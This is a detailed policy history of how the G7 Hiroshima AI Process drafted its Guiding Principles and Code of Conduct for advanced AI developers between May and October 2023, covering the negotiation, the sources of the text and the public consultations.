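# How the G7 Hiroshima Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct were drafted, May to October 2023

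## The May 2023 mandate and the working group that negotiated the texts

At their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) ordered a series of ministerial talks on generative artificial intelligence, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. On 30 October 2023 the leaders published two voluntary texts from the talks, a set of eleven Guiding Principles and a longer Code of Conduct, both for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems". The G7 set no technical threshold for that term, but mainly had in mind generative AI and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses.

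The governments negotiated in closed meetings. Outsiders know about the drafting from the texts released at each stage, Japanese ministry papers and minutes, and participants' accounts of their own roles.

### The G7 and the force of its texts

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission attend the leaders' summit. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) calls the EU a "non-enumerated" member. Each year one of the seven countries holds the presidency, hosts the summit and chairs the meetings of officials. Japan held the presidency in 2023.

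Nothing the G7 publishes is legally binding. The group has no founding treaty, legislature or court. A leaders' communiqué is a political statement, and each government decides whether and how to carry it out. The Hiroshima texts are weaker still, because they are addressed to companies and other organisations that were not parties to the talks. Lawyers call such documents soft law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that following the texts can help a company manage its risks, but that no mechanism guarantees that companies will follow them.

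A set of principles states aims in general terms, and a code of conduct sets out what an organisation should do to meet them. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) summarises one of the Guiding Principles as a call for investment in "robust security controls", covering physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats. A company could agree with that principle and still not know which safeguards would be enough, so the code is meant to list them. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) likewise describes the principles as the basis for a code with "detailed and practical guidance".

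### What the leaders ordered

The G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), dated 20 May, contains the mandate in two sentences of a long paragraph on digital policy that also covers metaverses and digital trade. The leaders told the responsible ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process. A working group of G7 officials was to hold the talks "in an inclusive manner" and work with two partner organisations. One was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with a large research secretariat. The other was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an initiative that governments launched in 2020 to run practical projects on AI.

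The discussions "could include" five topics:

- governance
- intellectual property rights, including copyright
- transparency
- foreign information manipulation, including disinformation
- responsible use of the technology

The G7's digital and technology ministers had already announced a forum on generative AI with the same five subjects at their meeting in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April, according to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), an analysis for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC.

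The leaders asked only for discussions. In their instruction, they did not mention principles or a code of conduct, and they did not single out developers. Ministers and officials added the principles, the code and the focus on developers later.

The year-end deadline is also ambiguous. In English, the ministers were to establish the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could mean that the talks should finish by then or only that they should have begun. The Japanese government's provisional translation matches the second reading, with the ministers to create the process within the year. Japan's Cabinet Office reproduces that translation in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), which also summarises the leaders' session of 19 May. In that summary, the ministers are to discuss generative AI promptly and report results by the end of the year, and Japanese officials planned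 around this stricter deadline.

### The working group

Six days after the communiqué, Japan's communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, announced that officials would hold their first working-level meeting on 30 May, as TRT World's *G7 leaders set to hold first meeting on AI regulation* (2023) reported. *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023), a set of slides published in late June by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also dates the meeting to 30 May. 上河辺 dates the group's founding to 30 May and its first meeting to 31 May, but the ministry convened the meeting, so its date is safer. The second meeting followed on 5 July. The work clearly continued through the summer, but only these two meetings can be dated with any confidence.

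The group's members were the national representatives who had handled AI in the preparatory talks for the ministers' April meeting in Takasaki. The ministry's slides also outline the planned process. Members would first answer a questionnaire, and the group would compile the answers and sort out the issues. Someone, whom the slides do not specify, would then write a first draft of an outcome, and members would revise it until they had a text for ministers to agree. The slides provide for online meetings and consultation by e-mail. Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023), a report of a session in Kyoto that October, also reports that the chair described online working group meetings. Software generated that report from transcripts, so it is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the plan.

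Yoichi Iida, an official of the communications ministry, chaired the working group. He had chaired the G7's working group on information technology in 2016. In 2019 he led the G20 talks that produced a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's, and was elected chair of the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, according to the profile in Asia Tech x Singapore's *Yoichi Iida* (2025). He therefore held a senior position at the OECD, one of the G7's two partner organisations, during the negotiation. By April 2024 he also chaired the executive committee of the other partner, GPAI, according to CSIS's *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024).

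Iida explained the assignment to Japanese experts at a meeting on 28 June, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023). Several experts complained that the government was focusing too much on generative AI. Iida agreed that it was only one kind of AI, but said the "homework" the leaders had set was a common G7 position on it, so the group had to concentrate on that. He expected the wider questions to go back to the OECD because the G7 had too little time for them.

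Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire in June 2023 and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. This analysis was the OECD's main contribution that year and became the stocktaking report for the ministers' meeting in September. GPAI's role is less clear. In July it published a paper proposing that developers of foundation models show, before release, a reliable way of detecting their models' output. The Japanese government said it welcomed GPAI's input, but no public document connects the paper to the drafting. Both bodies attended the September meeting as "invited international organizations", according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The seven countries and the EU made the decisions.

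### The August plan and the Japanese proposal

By early August Japan had a timetable, and Matsumoto said that the other G7 members had agreed to it. Japan's Cabinet Office's *広島AIプロセスの今後の進め方* (2023), a single page dated 4 August, sets out four steps:

- **Around September:** ministers meet online and settle an interim report.
- **9 October:** governments outside the G7, international organisations, industry, academics and civil society give their views at a high-level meeting in Kyoto, during the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum.
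- **Autumn:** the G7 leaders hold a video conference and receive the interim report.
- **November or December:** ministers meet online again, settle the results and report to the leaders.

Under this plan, the leaders would have received the finished product around the end of the year. They published the two texts on 30 October, before the plan's last step.

The AI Strategy Council, a panel of academics, lawyers and executives that advises the Japanese government, received the page and a second paper, whose title translates as "image of the interim results of the Hiroshima AI Process". In Japanese official usage, an "image" is a rough outline of what a document might look like. The agenda in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) marks the second paper as not for publication, and for the same reason the minutes omit the members' comments on the process and include only the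 opening and closing remarks. Matsumoto wanted the experts to help identify items that should become common principles. Hideki Murai, the prime minister's special adviser and head of the government's AI team, said that officials would now write a Japanese proposal for the interim report in light of the discussion, and that the negotiations might call for flexibility.

Another minister, Sanae Takaichi, reminded the council that the US government had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI developers in July, and said that Japan should coordinate with other major countries. Japan's government was therefore aware of the American commitments while it prepared its proposal, but her remarks do not show whether it took any wording from them.

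The ministers met on 7 September and issued a statement that listed ten possible principles for developers. The council met again the next day. In the Japanese Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), Murai gives the most direct public account of where the outline came from. He said Japan had agreed with the other members on the outline of international guidelines for AI developers, based on the Japanese proposal that the council had discussed in August.

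There is good reason to take Murai's account seriously, since he was close to the negotiation and spoke within a day of the ministers' meeting. The chair of a G7 group also normally tables the first draft. But he was reporting a success to his own government's advisers, and outsiders can't compare the August paper with what the ministers agreed because it remains unpublished. "On the basis of" could mean anything from light editing to a rewrite that kept the headings. According to the September minutes, a council member who had argued for including discussion with outside stakeholders was pleased to find it in the ministers' statement, which is a small sign of the experts' influence.

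### The transatlantic account

When the leaders released the final texts, the European Commission traced its work on a code of conduct to a meeting outside the G7. It had first announced its intention to write one on 31 May 2023, at a ministerial meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which the two sides coordinate policy. The Commission said it had since "actively worked with key international partners in the G7" on both the principles and the code.

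Reports from that meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, support the announcement. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, expected a draft within weeks and a final version for industry to sign "very, very soon", according to Reuters' *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). IET's *Voluntary AI ethics code could come within weeks, EU chief says* reported that she hoped to bring in Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India. Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* quoted the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, on voluntary codes "open to all like-minded countries". A law firm's note, Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023), provides the clearest link to the G7. It reported that the finished code, covering risk audits and transparency among other things, was to go to the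 G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal.

The AI section of the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), which the two sides agreed in Luleå, contains no code of conduct. It adds generative AI to an existing joint programme on measuring and managing AI risks, and describes this work as a complement to the Hiroshima AI Process. Vestager promised the code, and Blinken supported it, in front of the press one day after the G7 working group first met.

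Murai's and the Commission's accounts are compatible. Murai was talking about the outline of guidelines for developers that ministers approved in September, and the Commission about how its work on a code began. A Japanese draft may well have supplied the list of principles while the idea of a code for companies to sign came from the transatlantic side. This is a reconstruction, but the order of events gives it some support, since the leaders' instruction of 20 May does not mention a code and Vestager announced one eleven days later. Japan had also proposed voluntary guidelines for AI research and development to the G7 as early as 2016.

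### Different approaches to regulation

The members came to the talks with different domestic plans for regulating AI. The EU was finishing its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 and which became law in 2024. The act imposes binding duties according to risk, mostly on high-risk systems, and prohibits some uses. Canada had a binding bill before its parliament. The United States relied mainly on two voluntary instruments, the July commitments and a risk management framework that its standards agency had published in January 2023. Japan had non-binding guidelines, which two ministries were merging into a single set. But Takamura, an official of the communications ministry, told the experts on 28 June that the government had not given up on "hard law" and would fill gaps in existing statutes where it found them.

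The leaders acknowledged in Hiroshima that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" and called for interoperability between them, meaning that a company should be able to work under several national systems without starting over in each. On the EU side, Vestager presented the voluntary code as a safeguard while new laws were being prepared, and the Commission later described the G7 texts as the international complement to its binding rules. Takamura expected the G7 to agree mainly on matters of principle.

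Commentators usually infer that members settled on a voluntary text because it was the most they could all accept. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) find the G7's common ground in shared values such as human rights and in transparency, explainability and the prevention of bias, and judge that the code "aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members". The inference is plausible, because a voluntary text required no government to change its laws. But the leaders did not give this reason in May, and the choice of forum had already largely determined that the text would be voluntary, because binding rules would have needed a treaty or national legislation and the deadline was seven months away.

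Some in Japan worried about Europe's influence in the negotiations. At the June meeting Jitsuzumi, an expert who was not a negotiator, warned that Japan had one vote in the G7, while France, Germany and Italy acted together and effectively had four votes with the EU's seat. These were not literal votes, since the G7 works by consensus. Takamura described a looser arrangement in which the exact wording mattered much less. The G7 would agree on principles, the OECD would then revise its own, and each country would write rules in harmony with both. He said Japan's rules might still differ somewhat from those of the United States or Europe.

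## The OECD stocktaking report and the ministers' statement of 7 September 2023

The OECD published its stocktaking report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), on 7 September 2023, and the ministers annexed it to the statement they issued that day. The report had some influence on the statement, but the wording of most of the statement's ten principles is far closer to the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies on 21 July than to the report.

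### What the members told the OECD

The OECD secretariat compiled the answers to Japan's June questionnaire and wrote the report in July and August. In their answers, G7 members gave their views on the risks and opportunities of generative AI and on what the G7 might do together about them. According to 上河辺, the first chapter describes how generative AI had developed, using the OECD's own data, and the second analyses the answers.

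Every respondent named disinformation and the related manipulation of opinion as a risk. Most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. Canada's privacy commissioner gave the same order in parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca: disinformation, copyright, privacy, and then bias and discrimination. The opportunities included higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. Members' ideas for joint action included research into ways to distinguish AI-generated disinformation from other content.

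Only seven governments responded, or eight if the EU answered as a member, so one government's answer could change a risk's ranking. The answers reflect what worried them as policymakers and don't measure how often a harm occurs. The questionnaire also informed a negotiation among the same respondents, so an answer could serve as an opening position. The OECD cautions that the results are "a snapshot in time" that indicates trends from the first half of 2023.

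The agreement on disinformation is also not very surprising, because the leaders had already put disinformation and copyright among their five topics in May, and the ministers described the stocktaking as based on the priorities in the leaders' communiqué. The result on privacy is more informative, because most members raised it even though it was not one of the five topics.

### Two promises on different timetables

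The ministers met online for one hour on the evening of 7 September, with Matsumoto in the chair, according to a slide from Japan's Cabinet Office. An hour is too short to negotiate a text of fifteen paragraphs, so officials had presumably settled nearly all of it beforehand. In the September statement the G7 (2023) ministers endorsed four strands of work to put before their leaders:

- the OECD's stocktaking report
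- work towards international guiding principles for all "AI actors"
- a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems
- joint projects to support responsible AI tools and practices

The second strand covers all "AI actors", meaning developers, the organisations that deploy a system in a product or service, and the people who use it. The ministers aimed to have principles for all of them by the end of the year, as part of a "comprehensive policy framework" that they would keep updating as the technology changed. The third strand adds guiding principles specifically for developers and a code of conduct based on them, both of which would go to the leaders for discussion. The ministers set no date for these two documents, but called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" because the technology was improving so fast.

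The ministers' statement was the first public document of the Hiroshima AI Process to focus on developers. The ministers acknowledged that everyone in the chain shares responsibility for AI risks, and justified starting with developers by their "critical role in this moment". Starting there was also practical, because few organisations were building the most advanced models and some of them had just accepted written commitments in Washington. Principles for users would have had to suit hospitals, schools and private individuals.

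### The ten principles

The list appears in the eleventh paragraph, lettered a to j. In plain words, developers should:

- (a) take suitable safety measures, and consider risks to society, before they release a system
- (b) try to find and reduce its weaknesses after release
- (c) publish what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate
- (d) work towards responsible sharing of information among developers, governments, civil society and academia
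- (e) write and disclose plans for managing and reducing risks, including policies on privacy and on how the organisation governs its AI
- (f) invest in strong security, against hackers and against insiders who might steal or sabotage a system
- (g) develop and introduce watermarks, which are signals embedded in a system's output, or other means for users to recognise AI-generated content
- (h) give priority to research that reduces societal, environmental and safety risks, and to investment in the remedies
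- (i) give priority to building systems that help with the world's greatest problems, such as the climate crisis, global health or education
- (j) help to develop international technical standards, and bring their own work into line with them

The items contain no tests, thresholds or deadlines, and several use noncommittal verbs. Developers are to "endeavor" to find vulnerabilities and "work toward" sharing information.

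Ministers introduced the list by writing that the principles "could include but are not limited to" these items. "Could include" means that no government had yet promised to keep any particular item, and "not limited to" left room for the eleventh that the G7 later added. In its Japanese summary, which sounds firmer, the Cabinet Office reports that the ministers drew up a *kosshi*, a skeleton or outline, of the principles that would serve as the basis for the code. Both descriptions fit a text whose headings the members broadly accepted but whose wording they still expected to change.

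Two paragraphs later the ministers allowed each jurisdiction to take its own approach to the principles, through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments "or a combination of these". The EU could therefore pursue similar aims through its AI Act and the United States through agreements with companies, and both could say that they were following the G7. As a result, a company might be fined for ignoring a principle in one member country but face no penalty in another. The clause refers to "those guiding principles" directly after a sentence about principles for deployment and use, which did not yet exist, so read strictly it might cover only those. But the ministers had already written that the whole framework should fit their "respective domestic approaches", so they almost certainly meant the clause to cover all the principles.

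### How far the report shaped the list

The G7 ministers drew six main areas of concern from the stocktaking report: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and personal data, fairness, and security and safety. The principles reflect these six unevenly, which suggests that the report was not their template.

Security and safety received the most coverage, in items (a), (b), (f) and (h). Item (c) covers transparency, and the disclosure of risk plans in item (e) also supports it.

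No item deals specifically with disinformation, the one risk that every respondent named. Item (g), on labelling, comes closest, because people are harder to fool with a picture they know a machine made. But a watermark helps only if the tool's developer has added one and nobody has removed it, and it does nothing about falsehoods that people write themselves. A label also doesn't show whether the content is true. None of the ten items explicitly covers developers stopping people from using their systems for influence campaigns, although the "societal risks" in item (a) could be read to include such campaigns.

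The ministers' other measures against disinformation are in the fourth strand, outside the list. They planned projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, such as research on the best available techniques for distinguishing AI-enabled disinformation, including manipulation by foreign states. They also welcomed a "Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI", due to start later that year. The report's influence is clearest here, because the ministers wrote that the projects could include those that members had identified in it. They made no such link in the paragraph introducing the ten principles.

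On intellectual property, the ministers wrote only that they would "continue to consider" issues such as copyright protection as part of the principles. They gave no reason for the delay, but differences between their laws may explain it. *Generative AI*, a report by Malgieri and Kamath (2023) for the European think tank CERRE, describes Japan's copyright law as insulating the providers of foundation models from copyright claims. In the EU, rights holders can reserve their works against automated copying for data analysis, and AI Act negotiators were considering whether to call on model providers to respect such reservations. A principle precise enough to help authors would have had to favor one approach over the other. Japan was also still studying the matter at home. 上河辺 reports that its government convened an expert panel on AI and intellectual property in October 2023, a month after the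 ministers met.

The ministers deferred data protection and copyright in the same sentence, although item (e) does mention privacy policies. The G7 already had a separate channel for privacy. On 21 June the members' data protection authorities had adopted their own statement on generative AI, in which, according to 上河辺, they insisted that developers and providers must obey existing law. Fairness was among the ministers' six concerns, but none of the ten items mentions fairness, bias or discrimination.

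The dates also make it less likely that the report was the main source. The OECD was still drafting it in August, when Japanese officials were already preparing a proposal for the ministers' text. But the questionnaire answers existed by then, and officials may well have used them, so the report could have influenced the choice of subjects before it was published. The OECD claims only that the report "helped inform and structure discussions", which is credible.

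### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight voluntary commitments by companies, which intended them to remain in effect until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The G7 ministers did not adopt such a limit.

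All eight commitments have a counterpart in the G7 list, but two of the ten G7 items match none of the commitments, as the table shows.

| G7 item | White House commitment | Words in common | Main changes in the G7 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Safety before release | 1 | "societal risks" | No mention of red-teaming or of weapons risks |
| (b) Weaknesses after release | 4 | "vulnerabilities" | No mention of outside researchers or rewards for reporting flaws |
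| (c) Public reporting | 6 | "capabilities, limitations", "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Fairness and bias dropped; "sufficient transparency" added |
| (d) Information sharing | 2 | "Work toward", "information sharing among" | No description of what to share; civil society and academia added to the heading |
| (e) Risk management plans | None | None | New item |
| (f) Security | 3 | "Invest in", "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | No mention of model weights |
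| (g) Labelling | 5 | "Develop and deploy mechanisms", "enable users to" | All AI-generated content, where the companies promised only audio and visual |
| (h) Research on risks | 7 | "Prioritize research", "societal" | Environmental and safety risks added; bias, discrimination and privacy dropped |
| (i) Great challenges | 8 | "address", "greatest challenges" | Global health and education added as examples |
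| (j) Technical standards | None | None | New item |

Some of the matches are much stronger than others. "Vulnerabilities" is an ordinary word in computer security, and two groups of officials could easily both have used it. But two drafters working independently would be very unlikely to both ask, as in item (c), for a public report on capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", in that order. Items (f) and (g) are nearly as close. Outside the list, ministers also committed themselves to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the same three adjectives in the same order as in the American title, and to helping solve "society's greatest challenges", the exact phrase in the eighth commitment.

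The G7 text left out much of the detail in the American commitments. Under the first commitment, companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out what harm it can do. They were to focus on whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, assist in cyberattacks, control physical equipment or copy itself. The corresponding G7 item calls for "appropriate safety measures". The third commitment was about protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. The G7 version included these safeguards under security in general. These cuts made the text shorter and easier for eight parties to accept, but left most of the guidance for developers to the planned code.

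This comparison makes the omission of fairness easier to see. American companies had promised to discuss effects on fairness and bias in their public reports, and to prioritise research on avoiding discrimination. The G7 text closely follows the opening words of the headings that contained these promises, but leaves the promises out. The ministers probably didn't disagree about the importance of fairness, since they named it as a shared concern in the same document. They may have thought "societal risks" covered it, or wanted shorter sentences.

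Some items on the list have no American model. The second commitment calls for companies to develop and adopt technical standards through a joint forum, but item (j), on the same subject, has an older source within the G7. At Takasaki in April, the ministers had adopted an action plan that called for closer cooperation on international technical standards for AI. Item (e), on risk management plans, goes beyond the companies' promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. Items (a) and (b) both contain the phrase "placing on the market", a standard term of EU product law that also appears throughout the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The phrase adds almost nothing to the accompanying word "deployment", and it looks as if someone inserted it to make the text fit European legislation.

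### What the wording can prove about authorship

The shared phrases show beyond reasonable doubt that someone who worked on the G7 list had the American text or a draft of it, but they don't show who. American negotiators could have proposed their own government's language, and they had a reason to, because the White House had promised in its July document to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". But Japanese officials knew of the commitments and could equally have copied the phrases into their own proposal. The American wording would have been useful to a Japanese drafter who wanted American support and a text that major companies could accept.

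The wording does not contradict Japan's account, because a government can write the first draft and still take most of its sentences from elsewhere. The unpublished August proposal would settle much of the question by showing whether the American phrases were there from the start or were added during the negotiation.

Malgieri and Kamath give a rival account, saying in passing that the G7 developed the final principles and code "based on EU and US drafts". They cite no source and were writing about the October texts, so their remark is weak evidence for what happened in August. The September list lends some support to the claim of a US draft. It contains little evidence of an EU draft beyond the phrase "placing on the market", which a negotiator could have added to someone else's draft.

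## The October draft and the stakeholder consultation

The G7 governments first invited public comment on their work in October 2023. Japan held two open sessions in Kyoto on 8 and 9 October, and the EU and the United States then asked for written comments on eleven draft principles. The EU accepted comments for one week, and the leaders published the final texts ten days after that deadline. Japan planned to consult its own public only after publication.

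### The session of 8 October

The Internet Governance Forum is an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss internet policy. Japan hosted it in 2023, and the day before it opened, Japan's communications ministry held a ninety-minute panel on generative AI, moderated by Iida. The Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholoder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023) contains the raw captions, which garble several names. A second transcript, from Digital Watch, fills most of the gaps.

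Iida said that the working group had held dozens of online meetings since June and was still working on the ten items in the September statement and on the code. Before the ministers' April meeting, he said, he had tried to persuade European colleagues to accept a non-binding approach, but they were preparing binding law at home. The two sides could not find common ground, so the G7 settled on making its members' different systems work together. His account supports the usual inference that the members could not have agreed on a single way to regulate AI.

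Iida asked the seven panellists to focus on the benefits of the technology, and the speakers from the three companies mostly described their products. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta presented a competition for socially useful applications of the company's Llama 2 model as a way of keeping one of Meta's White House commitments. Hiroshi Maruyama of the Japanese company Preferred Networks talked about energy-efficient hardware and the search for new materials. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft came closest to advising the G7. She thought that governments, companies and civil society worked best together on one specific problem and should build on existing initiatives.

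The other speakers had further requests. Luciano Mazza de Andrade, of Brazil's foreign ministry, expected that few developing countries would ever have their own large language models. He said they would need models they could adapt, preferably open-source, and training data that reflected their languages and conditions. He also wanted Japan to coordinate with other organisations and build momentum at the UN, where every country has a seat. Bonifasius Wahyu Pudjianto, of Indonesia's communications ministry, asked for digital literacy programmes and more investment in start-ups. Amrita Choudhury, from an Indian civil society organisation, preferred guidelines to restrictions but worried about bias and accountability. She called the Hiroshima talks "an exclusive club of seven countries". Iida replied that the G7 had never tried to be exclusive and was always looking outward.

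No panellist discussed the wording of any of the ten items. The session gave officials a sense of what other countries wanted from AI but very little they could put into a draft.

### The high-level meeting of 9 October

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida opened the next day's session and promised that the Hiroshima AI Process would use the forum to hear a wide range of views. Junji Suzuki, who had succeeded Matsumoto as communications minister, then asked for "frank opinions" on the principles and the code. According to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2023), his outline of both included a point missing from the September list, that developers should ensure appropriate data go into their systems. The eleventh principle in the October draft covers this, so officials had evidently added it by that morning.

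Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher and a member of Japan's AI Strategy Council, put ten prepared questions to eight panellists. Several of her questions referred to a draft code, so some version of it must have existed, but neither the draft code nor the draft principles were public yet. Three of the panellists worked for Google or Meta, although one, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, attended as chair of the forum's leadership panel. The others came from the governments of Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and a Japanese university. None represented an advocacy group, though the journalist Maria Ressa called for an end to "surveillance for profit" in a speech beforehand.

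This panel did address the draft's subjects. Cerf wanted developers to disclose where their training material came from and under what conditions their systems misbehave. Denise Wong, of Singapore's media and data regulator, wanted them also to disclose how they had tested a model and whether they would train it further on what users typed in. She also proposed a framework to divide responsibilities among the companies involved in a system. Nick Clegg of Meta asked for common standards for detecting AI-generated images and video before the many elections of 2024, but left out text.

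Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the ITU, wanted the principles and the code to cover universal internet access, perhaps with company commitments on skills. Mazza argued that the G7 should count a wider gap between rich and poor countries as a risk of AI. On monitoring, Jun Murai of Keio University favoured self-assessment combined with checks by an independent body. Cerf was less sure how anyone would measure compliance, because the quality of a language model's answers is hard to assess.

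Suzuki closed by saying the government would aim to reflect these opinions in the process. A month later, he told the AI Strategy Council in written remarks that participants from inside and outside the G7 had expressed support and high expectations (Cabinet Office of Japan, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). He did not mention any changes made to the texts as a result of the meeting.

### Did ministers approve the draft in Kyoto?

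G7 members probably agreed on the draft on 9 October, the same day as the high-level session. According to slides for the council's November meeting, published by Japan's Cabinet Office, members met informally at the forum that day. They reached "basic agreement" on the principles for developers and agreed on the draft to put out for public comment. The August plan had scheduled only the stakeholder session for that date.

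The slides do not list who took part. But the European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), released four days later, says that G7 ministers had agreed on the draft for consultation. EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023) says that Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, was in Kyoto on 8 and 9 October and launched the consultation there with Suzuki. It is unclear whether all the members sent a minister or some consented through officials.

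The draft was settled that day, so the panellists can have had little influence on it. Any effect they had would have come in the three weeks before the leaders published the final texts.

### The Commission's survey

The Commission released the draft on Friday 13 October and gave respondents until 13:00 Brussels time on the following Friday. Anyone could answer, but only in English. The full form is public because the professional services firm EY (2023) published its completed copy, which carries a time stamp of 12:44 on the last day. After some questions about the respondent, the Commission asked:

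- whether the principles should apply to developers, deployers, distributors or others
- how important each of the eleven principles was, on a scale from 1 to 5
- who should monitor compliance: a trusted international organisation, national organisations, the companies themselves or nobody
- what respondents would add or change, in at most 3,000 characters

The Commission could learn little from the scores about how well the principles were worded. Someone who thought a principle vital but badly worded would presumably have given it a 5. Any objections to the wording of all eleven principles then had to fit into about 500 words. The question about monitoring was more open, because the G7 members had committed in the draft only to developing proposals for monitoring.

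Jourová's visit had been advertised as the start of a consultation on the code of conduct, but the survey was about the principles, and the Commission attached only those to the form. Respondents therefore could not comment on the detailed actions companies would be asked to take.

The Commission told respondents that their answers would "inform the EU's position" in the G7 talks. As one negotiating party, the EU could press a suggestion on the other members or drop it. In the press release, reprinted in EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said he was pleased that the AI Act's key principles served "as inspiration" for international approaches. The wording of the September list only slightly supports his claim about the Act's influence.

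### Consultations elsewhere in the G7

The United States ran its own consultation. The Patent and Trademark Office and the Departments of State and Commerce asked for "initial public comment" on the draft, according to Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023). The government collected comments through an online form (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce, State Gather Initial Public Input on G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). Two published responses are dated 24 October, which suggests a deadline around then, six days before the leaders' announcement.

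In their November slides, Japanese officials mention public comment only by the EU, the United States and Japan. People in France, Germany and Italy could answer the Commission's survey. There is no sign that Canada or the United Kingdom held its own consultation on the draft.

### What respondents asked for

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, made the most basic objection. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, published with the council's answer to the Commission, Shrishak (2023) warned that the principles might not be enough because people harmed by AI systems could not complain to a regulator or go to court. The answer itself made more limited proposals, perhaps because the Commission had not asked whether the principles should be voluntary. The council wanted developers to withdraw a system from the market if they could not control its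 risks, and to report near misses as well as serious incidents. It also asked for national and international monitoring bodies that would publish regular reports.

The council's other proposal was to turn a sentence in the draft's introduction into a separate principle. The sentence said that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, harm people or facilitate terrorism, among other things. SIIA (2023), a trade association of American software and information companies, wanted to weaken the same sentence. In its letter to the State and Commerce Departments, it proposed that developers should answer only for systems that they could "reasonably" expect to have such effects. It compared AI to a hammer, which can repair a chair or injure someone, and argued that no developer can rule out every misuse. The comparison is fair for unforeseeable misuse, but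 developers can test for many harmful uses before release, and SIIA's wording would still cover harms that they should have expected.

Respondents also disagreed about who should follow the principles. SIIA wanted the G7 to copy the limit in the White House commitments, which would have exempted every product then on the market. EY, by contrast, suggested including investors and governments that fund AI development. In *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct* (2023), the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, called for obligations that increase with a company's size.

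Both SIIA and EY argued for limits on who would see information about incidents. SIIA cited privacy law, contracts and trade secrets. EY said companies are reluctant to reveal weaknesses widely, and expected them to cooperate more if they could report in confidence to their peers or a trusted expert body. EY also supported outside checks on compliance, with independent certification for some higher-risk systems. It had a commercial interest in that proposal because it sells assurance services. SIIA accepted independent testing for certain high-risk uses but did not want it to become the default.

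American respondents divided most clearly over the eleventh principle, on data, whose text dealt with respect for copyrighted material. *DPE's Response to Department of Commerce and Department of State's Request* (2023), from the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, strongly supported this language and the call for transparency about datasets. SIIA feared that governments would read the copyright language as a call for new copyright laws while American courts were still deciding whether developers may train models on protected works. It preferred a plain statement that companies should comply with existing law.

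Some suggestions had no obvious opponent. Davies, in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, proposed on behalf of the campaign group Connected by Data adding a principle on involving affected communities in overseeing AI. SIIA, like Clegg in Kyoto, pointed out that nobody could yet reliably identify AI-generated text, and wanted the labelling principle to focus on audio, images and video.

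### The governments' answer and Japan's later consultation

The governments had two general answers to the complaint that the principles lacked force. The Commission said in the survey that the G7 texts would complement the "legally binding rules" of the AI Act. It also called the principles a "living document" that the G7 might add to after the leaders endorsed it.

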